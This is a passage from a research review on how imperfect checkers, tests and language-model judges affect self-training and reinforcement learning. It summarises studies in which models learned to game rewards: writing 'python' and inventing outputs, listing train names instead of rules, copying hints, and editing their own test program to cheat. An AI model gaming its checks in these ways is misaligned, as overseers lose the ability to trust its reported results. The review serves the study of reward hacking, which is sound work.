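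The rule predicts no gain at zero precision. This fits the result for the syntax-only set, but training on the near-miss set produced a gain of 2.11 points, so the gain must also depend on how wrong the incorrect programs are. The choice of correct programs must matter too, since training on two sets made up entirely of correct programs produced different gains, 5.15 and 7.39 points.

If precision stayed the same from round to round, then under the proportional rule a filter would lose the same share of the available gain each time, roughly a quarter at 75% precision.

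Wrong programs also did harm beyond displacing correct ones. Zhou and colleagues deleted a quarter of their 944 correct programs and trained on the remaining 708. This lowered the score by 0.91 points, a loss small enough to be chance. Filling the gaps with wrong programs lowered it by 2.17 points. Training on wrong programs may also lead to other bad habits. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that programs which passed standard tests but failed extended ones were worse in other respects, such as following naming conventions.

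By contrast, hiding three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference, as described earlier. That result depends on two features of the experiment, so it does not show that a filter can safely reject any number of correct programs. Every problem kept its full quota of examples, so none dropped out of training, and the sets with hidden programs contained no false positives. When a filter also accepts near-misses, each correct program it rejects raises their share of what it accepts, as happened with the lopsided filter. Zhou and colleagues also tested a set with both kinds of error, and its loss of 0.87 points was close to the 0.79 predicted from its false positives alone. But they fixed the share of false positives in advance, so the rejections could not increase it.

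In their reinforcement-learning runs, false negatives did more harm than false positives at the same J, which shows why the training method matters. With clean verdicts, 48.8% of the groups of attempts received identical verdicts, so the model learned nothing from them. False positives lowered that share to 36.7% and false negatives to 14.1%. False negatives produced mixed verdicts in many groups where every attempt was correct, and each time the model learned to avoid a correct program. These runs used only 50 problems, chosen because the model solved each one 25% to 75% of the time, so the relative harm of the two errors could differ on harder problems.

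### Why accepted answers to hard problems are more often false

Let α be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, and ε the filter's false-positive rate. If the filter accepts every correct attempt, Bayes' rule gives

share of accepted attempts that are false = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

The filter in the earlier example accepted 10% of failed attempts. With that filter, the share of accepted attempts that are actually failures rises from 2% to 83% as the success rate falls from 80% to 2%.

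He and colleagues measured this with the tests from TACO, another collection of programming problems. When a program written by a 7-billion-parameter model passed these tests, it was correct 96% of the time on the easiest problems and 18% of the time on the hardest. For the stronger GPT-4o, the figures were 99.8% and 63%.

The formula does not include the number of attempts per problem, but allowing more attempts changes which problems reach the training set. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 80% and half have 2%, ε is 10%, and developers keep one accepted answer per problem. With two attempts each, the filter accepts at least one answer for 97% of the easy problems and 22% of the hard ones, and 17% of the kept answers are false. With sixteen attempts and the same model and filter, it accepts at least one answer for nearly all the easy problems and 87% of the hard ones, and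 40% of the kept answers are false.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived this effect in *Mining or Synthesis?* and checked it by hand. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program compared the final answers with a key. Rao and colleagues grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. In the two groups that took longer, every earlier attempt had failed. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted answers from each group, and two language models graded 1,000 from each.

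| Attempts needed | False, by human graders | False, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False, by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Since the final answers matched the key, these false positives are mostly right answers with reasoning that does not support them. With 100 answers per group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the step to 49% is hard to attribute to chance. The first group also excludes problems on which the first two attempts both succeeded, so 28% is not the rate for easy problems. The model graders showed the same trend but flagged far fewer errors, so a developer who used one of them as a reference check would think the training data was much cleaner than it was.

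Zhou and colleagues tested whether more search can make up for a weaker filter by raising the number of programs per training problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Scores on held-out problems rose by 1.62 points with the strict filter and by 0.31 points with the near-miss filter, though the second gain could be zero. The strict filter with 8 programs per problem beat the near-miss filter with 32 by 1.78 points. However, the near-miss filter again excluded fully correct programs, so extra search could not add any to the training set. A filter that accepted both near-misses and fully correct programs would presumably benefit more from extra search.

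A search that adjusts to the filter's verdicts may do worse than the formula implies. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a verifier that is reliable on isolated attempts can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its feedback.

As a model gets better at a problem over several rounds, more of its attempts are correct, which raises precision on that problem. Average precision can still fall if harder problems enter the training set at the same time.

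### When a looser rule helps

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues. They filtered programs written by a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, using unit tests written by the same model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of the accepted programs, along with other data that stayed the same. In most of the four programming languages they tested, setting the pass threshold at 60% to 80% of the tests worked better than requiring a program to pass them all.

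Much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the tests. Coding experts reviewed the model-written tests for 300 programs and found only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. So a program that failed a model-written test was often good, and relaxing the threshold recovered it. The APPS tests are handwritten, so failing one is better evidence that a program is wrong.

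The choice of problems also differs. Gureja and colleagues found that requiring more tests removed hard problems disproportionately, and that training sets with more hard problems produced models that scored 6 points higher than sets with more easy ones. A looser rule can therefore help by letting hard problems back in, even if some of their solutions are flawed. When they compared passing and failing programs for the same problems, the passing programs won by 3 points. Zhou and colleagues found a lead of 3.3 points for correct programs over near-misses on problems that all their filters covered. (The comparison is rough, because the failing programs of Gureja and colleagues passed only 5% of their tests on average and were hardly near-misses.)

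Loosening the rule also helped only when the tests were thorough. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by about a point with tests designed to catch edge cases, but reduced it by half a point with basic tests. These differences are small, but their direction makes sense because passing 70% of a demanding suite is much stronger evidence that a program works than passing 70% of a trivial one.

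In both studies, correct examples are better than wrong ones, but the studies differ on how often a strict filter throws correct ones away. That loss could matter more in a loop than in a single round. A test suite can be strict but uneven, rejecting half of all good programs while missing a common bug, and loosening such a suite might slow drift. Gureja and colleagues could not observe this because a fixed outside model wrote all their programs, so the trained model never wrote the next batch.

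### Loops that ran for several rounds

Rao and colleagues came closer to a multi-round test by running four rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. With 16 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute the decline to a growing number of lucky guesses. The decline fits a buildup of near-misses, but it is small, and they did not track the precision of the accepted answers from round to round. On Qwen3-4B, the run with 16 attempts ended with a higher score than the runs with fewer.

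Their own method makes only two attempts at each problem. If both fail, it shows the model the correct answer and asks for a corrected solution. It keeps that solution only if the model reaches the correct answer when continuing from its reasoning. The score rose from 19.8% to 22.2% over the four rounds. Without the check on the reasoning, it reached 21.0%, so the stricter filter helped, but final scores alone don't show whether its advantage grew.

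Another experiment used a deliberately flawed filter. In its answer key, 0 replaced the correct answer for 20% of the problems, so the filter accepted 0 and rejected the correct answer. The table shows the benchmark scores after each round.

| Attempts per problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |

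The two-attempt run got steadily worse under a rule that never changed, and the damage per round grew. This resembles the progressive harm that a lenient filter might cause, but false positives don't explain it well, because the run with 16 attempts found answers matching the false key far more often (28.1% against 4.3%) and suffered much less. Rao and colleagues attribute the damage to a shortage of training pairs, but the two-attempt run had only 12% fewer pairs than the same method with a clean key, which ended at 21.7%. DPO also trains against rejected answers, so correct answers that the false key rejected may have caused some of the damage.

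*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer contrast. A very small model learned to add longer and longer numbers over eight rounds, training on answers made by splitting each sum in two and joining the model's answers to the halves. For 1133 + 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and joining 33 and 77 gives the correct 3377. For 1160 + 2245, joining the answers gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the second half produces a carry. The model kept extending its range when a filter removed such cases, but without a filter it improved at first and then deteriorated. Unfiltered errors can therefore undo early progress, but this loop is a special case. The numbers got longer every round, and each round's training answers were built from the previous model's answers, so errors could multiply in a way they can't in ordinary rejection sampling.

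In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on APPS, but only with a strong filter that averaged 184 tests per problem. They compared it with the original suite, which averages about five tests, for only one round. The stronger tests raised first-try success from 20.9% to 21.5% on introductory problems and from 1.7% to 3.2% on harder ones.

Progress slows even in loops with exact filters, so a slowdown in a lenient loop is not a sign that its standard is loosening. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, repeated a two-round loop with an exact verifier four times. On average, the model's ceiling rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier problems, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones.

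### An experiment that would decide it

The APPS experiments need only a modest extension. Two self-training loops would start from the same model, one accepting only programs that pass every test and the other accepting any that pass at least half. Each loop would run for five or more rounds, sampling new programs from its own latest model. Both would use the same training problems, number of accepted programs and amount of training.

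After every round, a much larger test suite that neither loop uses would measure precision, the fraction of accepted programs that are correct, for each problem. In the lenient loop, falling precision on the same problems would suggest that near-misses build up over rounds, while steady precision would suggest that the filter lets through a constant share of wrong programs.

A third loop could use the lenient filter and also reject 20% of fully correct programs at random. If the theory is right, drift should be stronger there than in the plain lenient loop, even though the filter is stricter. Running each loop with and without reference solutions in the training set would also be useful, because Zhou and colleagues included reference games in every round, which could hide drift.

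The differences may be small, so the experiment would need several training seeds and a measure of its own noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* that noise is easily mistaken for a result. They ran three rounds of self-training with two filters, one checking answers against a key and the other taking a majority vote among the model's own answers. With a single training seed, the vote appeared to do less damage than the answer key. Over several seeds, however, the same method lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one it gained. They also tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, sampling one answer per problem each time, and it appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine.

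Compute should not be much of an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues report that three rounds of writing games, filtering them and retraining took tens of GPU-hours on a single GPU.

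## Reinforcement learning with fixed checkers that accept wrong answers

Reinforcement learning experiments run longer than the rejection-sampling experiments. A model trains for hundreds of steps against a checker whose rule never changes, and researchers can score the same attempts with a reference check during training. Two such studies from 2026 reached opposing results. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic checker, and accuracy either stalled well short of its potential or fell almost to zero. Zhang used programming tests that actually miss bugs, and the resulting models were about as good as models trained with far more thorough tests.

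### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

The arithmetic problems involved adding and subtracting decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems. An exact checker also scored every attempt but had no influence on training. The table shows the percentage of 500 fresh problems that each model solved on a single try.

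| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
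| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did the least damage overall, as the J index of Rad and colleagues would predict, but OLMo still lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, at least within 500 steps.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a larger test of random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the short Python tasks of MBPP and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. The model's average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 with clean results. The score stayed within one percentage point of this when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. These figures are rough because there were so few problems and training runs, and the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

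Reversing a whole group turns every attempt's weight A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average weight is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

When the results of 20% of groups are reversed, the model still gets 60% of the clean signal, in the right direction. Reversing individual attempts does more harm because it also scrambles the comparison within each group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of groups and 0.900 with no errors.

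Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of questions.

We can learn little from these results about a filter that lets particular near-misses through, because Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time the model met a problem. A wrong program that was rewarded once would not reliably be rewarded again, and they acknowledge that their noise does not represent lasting blind spots. The outcome was quite different when they replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted the test results. The validation score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the small model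 kept rising. With a larger model as the judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and held. They ran each judge only once, but consistent errors by the small model are an obvious possible explanation for the decline.

### Nearly right answers

A lenient checker can accept any number within a set tolerance of the correct answer. For the sum above, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and a 100% tolerance anything from 0 to about 159.3. In the runs of Egashira and colleagues, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. True accuracy leveled off far below the level reached by training with the exact checker.

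Making the tolerance ten times wider made little difference, lowering Qwen's score by 2.3 points and OLMo's by 3.5. Presumably both models soon learned to give answers within either range, after which the narrow range gave them no more guidance than the wide one.

A false-positive rate near 1 doesn't prove that near-misses built up, as the programming example at the start showed. Since nearly everything passed by the end, precision was about equal to true accuracy, roughly 67% to 69% for Qwen and 51% to 54% for OLMo. The accuracy curve also looks like the lenient filter's in the three-filter example, with an early improvement followed by a stable mix of answers. Near-misses did build up slightly under a fixed rule in one variant, which used an algorithm called Dr. GRPO. Accuracy held steady until around step 200 and then slipped a little, and the model began to write more answers that were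 close but wrong as the decline started.

Next, Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that it lay on only one side of the correct answer. This checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, yet it produced worse results, especially for OLMo, whose accuracy collapsed. Counting false positives before training would therefore have ranked the two checkers in the wrong order. Suppose the correct answer is 79.637 and the checker accepts answers from there up to about 87.6. A model whose answers center on 79.637 fails whenever it lands slightly low, while one whose answers center on 83 has room for error on both sides. The reward therefore pulls the model away from the correct answer, much as the filter in the regression model of Yi and colleagues pulled estimates toward the middle of the range it accepted.

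A better starting model did not help either. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, accuracy collapsed under every two-sided tolerance the researchers tried except the tightest, 0.01%, where it only leveled off. That tolerance accepts answers within about 0.008 of 79.637. The researchers suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness taught it little. That would explain a plateau, but it explains the drop in accuracy less clearly.

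### One word that always passes

The two keyword checkers accept any attempt that contains the keyword, even if the answer is wrong. A model rewarded for "Certainly" starts with "Certainly!" and then mostly does the arithmetic correctly. Once every attempt starts this way, they all pass and learning stops, as with the tolerance. A model rewarded for "python" instead writes code that looks like Python and makes up the output, because it can't run the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054.

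The "python" run is the clearest experimental case so far of standard drift under a fixed rule. By the end, the checker accepted nearly every answer, though only about 1% to 2% were correct.

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average weight that attempts containing the phrase would have received from an exact checker. If one of four attempts is correct, the formula given earlier assigns it a weight of +1.73 and each wrong attempt −0.58. If the phrase appears in the correct attempt and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in that group is the average of their weights, +0.58. A positive value means that attempts with the phrase tend to be better than the rest.

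They then trained OLMo with about 60 three-word trigger phrases, one per run. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's attempts. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
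| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in good work spread along with it and lead to a plateau, even if they start out fairly rare. Phrases that tend to appear in bad work are harmless when rare, because the model drops them as it improves, but they can take over when they are common. In the last row, the model ended up repeating the instructions without ever giving an answer. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" checker worked as well as an exact one.

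The effect also depends on how consistently the checker makes its mistake. When it wrongly rewarded the word "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally.

### Tests that miss real bugs

Zhang studied checker errors that occurred naturally instead of planting them. One arm based the reward on the original MBPP tests, and the other based it on the far larger suite of automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang first used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the questions and criteria before collecting the data.

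In the Qwen runs, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weaker, original tests than with the extended ones. On 292 held-out tasks, all scored with extended tests, the model trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for calling the difference small.

Zhang then reviewed all 2,821 programs in the Qwen runs that had earned a reward but failed the extended tests. Only 47.6% contained real bugs (95% interval 36% to 61%). For the others, the extended tests were often wrong. For example, one task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extended tests require 0. The estimated share of real bugs started at 68.8% and fell each time the review found more faulty tests, so a developer who relied on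 the extended tests without reviewing them would have considerably overstated the problem. The share was 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs had the least thorough review.

In the Qwen runs, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, and roughly 7% had real bugs. The share that failed hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and declined slightly for DeepSeek.

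A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for DeepSeek and Llama, with three seeds per arm. It tracked how often false positives were the only accepted programs in their group, because those groups push the model only toward wrong code. None of the 12 runs showed a clear rise. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the test would usually have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, because the test would more likely than not have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run.

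The small held-out gap is weak evidence that accepting wrong answers does no harm, because training improved the models little to begin with. They gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 or 1.7 on a second benchmark, whereas the arithmetic models gained 65 and 77 points with an exact checker. In the rejection-sampling experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the gain from training was proportional to precision. If the same held here, a precision of 85% to 93% would reduce the gain by about 0.1 to 0.4 points. Zhang measured a gap of 0.20 points, which is within that range, so the result fits a constant loss from accepted wrong answers at least as well as it fits no harm.

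An exploratory analysis covered 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, where harm would be easiest to see. The Qwen model trained with stronger tests led by 1.6 points, but five tasks accounted for most of the lead. With DeepSeek, the model trained with stronger tests scored lower.

### Selecting old errors and learning new ones

Zhang argues that the training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. In selection, the filter accepts wrong programs that the untrained model would have written anyway, so the share of false positives should be at its usual level from the first steps. If the models were instead learning to write a kind of wrong program because earlier ones had earned rewards, the share should climb.

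Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones, almost the same share as during training. This audit takes little compute, and a task's score on it predicted the task's share of false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all the false positives came from 18 tasks.

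Zhang also looked at 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, each with a typical wrong output. On nine of them, the untrained models gave that output at least as often as the trained ones, once both sets of programs had been through the weak tests. Other ways of counting give seven or ten tasks. The models also did not converge on the same wrong program. On one heavily affected task, all 55 faulty programs were different.

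*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks more like learning. In each puzzle, the model is given a set of trains, some labeled eastbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. To catch this, the researchers also rename all the trains and test the same answer again, which makes a list of names fail while a real rule still works.

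Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained for about 500 steps each, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming check. In the simple-checker run, the checker's reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming stopped improving, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the other run. There was only one run of each kind, but the timing is hard to reconcile with a leak that was there from the start. However, there are no samples from the untrained model, so lists may have been present all along but too rare to show up.

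Selection can still lead to collapse, though. The arithmetic models that collapsed were also amplifying something they already did occasionally. The "python" habit was dangerous because it could spread so much once the checker rewarded it.

### What separates the cases

The most important difference seems to be whether one trick works on every task. Naming the trains passes the checker on every train puzzle, and writing "python" does the same on every sum. The bugs in the MBPP programs are tied to particular tasks, so training has no general habit to strengthen. For example, returning the next-to-last item of a sorted list passes the tests for one task but doesn't help with the next.

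Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction in their survey, counting the errors in the MBPP tests among those a model cannot exploit. That may be slightly too strong, because a model can exploit each weak test suite by writing code with a bug the suite misses, although it has to do so one task at a time.

A general trick has an advantage because it passes every time, while honest attempts pass only when they are right. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts use the trick, honest attempts are right 60% of the time, and each new model copies the mix of accepted attempts. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 10 tricks and 54 honest ones, so the trick's share rises to 16%. After five rounds it is 59%. If the trick passes only half the time, it passes less often than honest attempts and fades, as happened with "python" at 50%. At 80%, the trick should spread at first and fade once honest accuracy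 passes 80%, and the Qwen run did decline before recovering. "Certainly" is different because a model can use the word and still do honest work.

The same arithmetic suggests that tricks spread fastest on hard tasks, where honest solutions rarely pass. Helff and colleagues found this pattern in finished models. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and on none of the 250 easiest. GPT-5 did so on only 4 of the 1,000 puzzles overall.

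This calculation treats rare and common tricks alike, but in the arithmetic experiments "let me verify" died out while the more common "reason step by" took over. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer an explanation for why frequency matters in reinforcement learning. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that come from an automatic check.) They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. Training increases q whenever

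(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moving the model's parameters in the direction s_G makes correct attempts more likely. The direction s_H does the same for wrong attempts that pass, and s_N for rejected attempts. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct attempts over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more, and negative if learning to produce correct attempts displaces those errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors are reinforced more strongly as they become more common. The pass rate p affects only the speed of change.

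In the simplest case there is one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors increase their share only if they already make up more than half of the answers the checker accepts. The threshold can be lower when answers share parameters, as they do in any real model. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, errors that began at 30% of accepted attempts increased their share, while true accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy improved when errors began at 10% and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

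They also built an extreme case in which a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This is close to the worst situation a fixed checker could create, because copying a hint is easy, always passes the checker and was common from the start.

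| Task | What the checker wrongly accepts | Does one trick work everywhere? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, with a tolerance | Answers that are close | Yes | Plateau from about step 50, collapse in some versions |
| Sums, with "python" | Anything containing the word | Yes | Collapse |
| Digit replacement | A copied hint | Yes | 99.4% accepted, 2.2% correct |
| Train puzzles | A list of names | Yes | True score stalls from about step 250 |
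| Short Python programs | Bugs that three tests miss | No | No measurable growth by step 800 |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The smaller arithmetic model had 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than the models in Zhang's study, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same mix of plateaus and collapse when they repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. Size may still matter indirectly. A larger model can solve more tasks without tricks, so it has less reward to gain from them, but it may also be able to find tricks that a smaller one cannot.

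The length of training matters most when the trick is rare at first. The arithmetic models reached the tolerance within about 50 steps, while the train puzzles took about 250. Helff and colleagues also compared two released 32-billion-parameter models. OLMo-3 never listed trains, while OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, did so on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. A 250-step experiment on either model could easily have missed such a small effect. The 800-step runs on MBPP make slow growth less likely for models of that size, though they reused the same 250 short tasks, and longer programs might offer more general shortcuts.

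### What carries over to rejection sampling

The result for random errors should carry over well, since in theory rejection sampling also weeds out wrong attempts whenever J is above zero.

The plateau under a tolerance probably also occurs with rejection sampling, for a slightly different reason. When the filter accepts every answer, GRPO would stop training, while rejection sampling continues but only trains the model to imitate itself. The model could still drift if near-misses are easier to learn than correct answers. The one-sided tolerance seems likely to cause problems in both methods, since the regression results on off-center filters come from repeated filtering and retraining, without rewards.

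The results on collapse are harder to apply to rejection sampling. When some attempts in a group pass by using the trick, GRPO pushes the model away from the honest attempts that failed. Rejection sampling only leaves those attempts out, so the trick should take over more slowly. But the frequency threshold also comes from the way reinforcement learning updates the model. The copying calculation has no threshold, and a trick that starts at 1% of attempts grows by the same factor each round as one that starts at 10%. Rejection sampling may therefore collapse more slowly but be worse at eliminating a rare trick. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

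The MBPP audit applies almost directly to rejection sampling, whose first round also consists of sampling programs from an untrained model and keeping those that pass the tests. If a developer kept every passing program in that round, 15.3% of them would be false positives, as in the audit. Keeping only one passing program per task would give hard tasks more weight and probably raise that share. Whether the share would stay flat over later rounds, as it did over 800 steps, depends on how closely each model reproduces the mix of correct and incorrect programs that were accepted.

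A few bad examples in the accepted set could also affect later reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could edit the program that tested them. Researchers first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the worked solutions also learned to cheat, but their true performance leveled off instead of collapsing.

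## Language-model judges that give credit for partly met criteria

Tasks such as giving medical advice have no answer key and no test suite. To train models on them, developers write a rubric for each prompt, which lists criteria and gives each one a weight for its importance. A second language model, the judge, reads the response and marks every criterion as met or not met. The reward adds up the results:

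reward = (weight of the criteria marked as met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Some rubrics also list faults, such as inventing a source, and a response earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

A response that meets half of its criteria gets about half the reward, as it should. But the judge can be too lenient when a response meets only part of a single criterion. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend ice for a sprained ankle and say how long to apply it, and the response only mentions ice. The judge must give full credit or none, and if it gives full credit, it rewards the response for a criterion it didn't fully meet. Rubrics in this research often have 10 to 30 criteria, so the judge could make this error many times on each response.

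Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting too much. They also cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, in which balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85% (guessing scores 50%).

### Measuring errors in newly earned credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. As a reference check, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

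Before training, they compared the judges with the panel's majority vote on responses to 1,000 medical prompts. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, while the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly rejected 3.2%. The panel found that the untrained model met roughly 30% of the criteria. If these responses met about the same share, the weak judge accepted 77% of met criteria and 15% of unmet ones, for a J of about 0.63. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, such a judge should slow learning without reversing it. On the same assumption, about 31% of the credit the weak judge gave would have been wrong, compared with 15% for the strong judge.

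To see what happened during training, the researchers tested each model every 25 steps on the same 300 prompts per subject. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and asked how many of these the panel rejected. They call the result the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

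Here is an invented example for a question about a sprained ankle.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest | 2 | Met | Met | All accept |
| Advises ice and says for how long | 3 | Not met | Met | All reject |
| Lists two signs of a fracture | 4 | Not met | Met | All accept |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | Not met | Met | Two accept, one rejects |

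The judge's reward rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 8, and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for 3 of that 8, so the exploitation rate is 37.5%. The panel is split on the last criterion, so it does not count as an error. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative. A criterion that the model meets, loses and meets again counts as new each time, so the rate is not a running total.

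Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The judges' errors before training imply medical rates of 15% for the strong judge and 31% for the weak one. The strong judge's rate stayed near 15%, as it would if the judge kept making errors at the same rate, while the weak judge's rate rose to about twice the implied 31%. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

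If the rate had risen only because the model met the easy criteria first and later gains came from harder ones, on which any judge makes more mistakes, it should have risen under the strong judge too. The panel's scores also suggest that near-misses built up. In the weak medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. So a falling share of the credited work deserved its credit, though the prompts and the judge stayed the same. This is standard drift in the sense used here. Each condition had only one run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

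### More of the same mistakes

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. One medical criterion, for example, requires the response to explain that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column of the table gives invented responses that might wrongly pass.

| Kind of mistake | Share of cases | Response that might pass |
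|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Plasma rises more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
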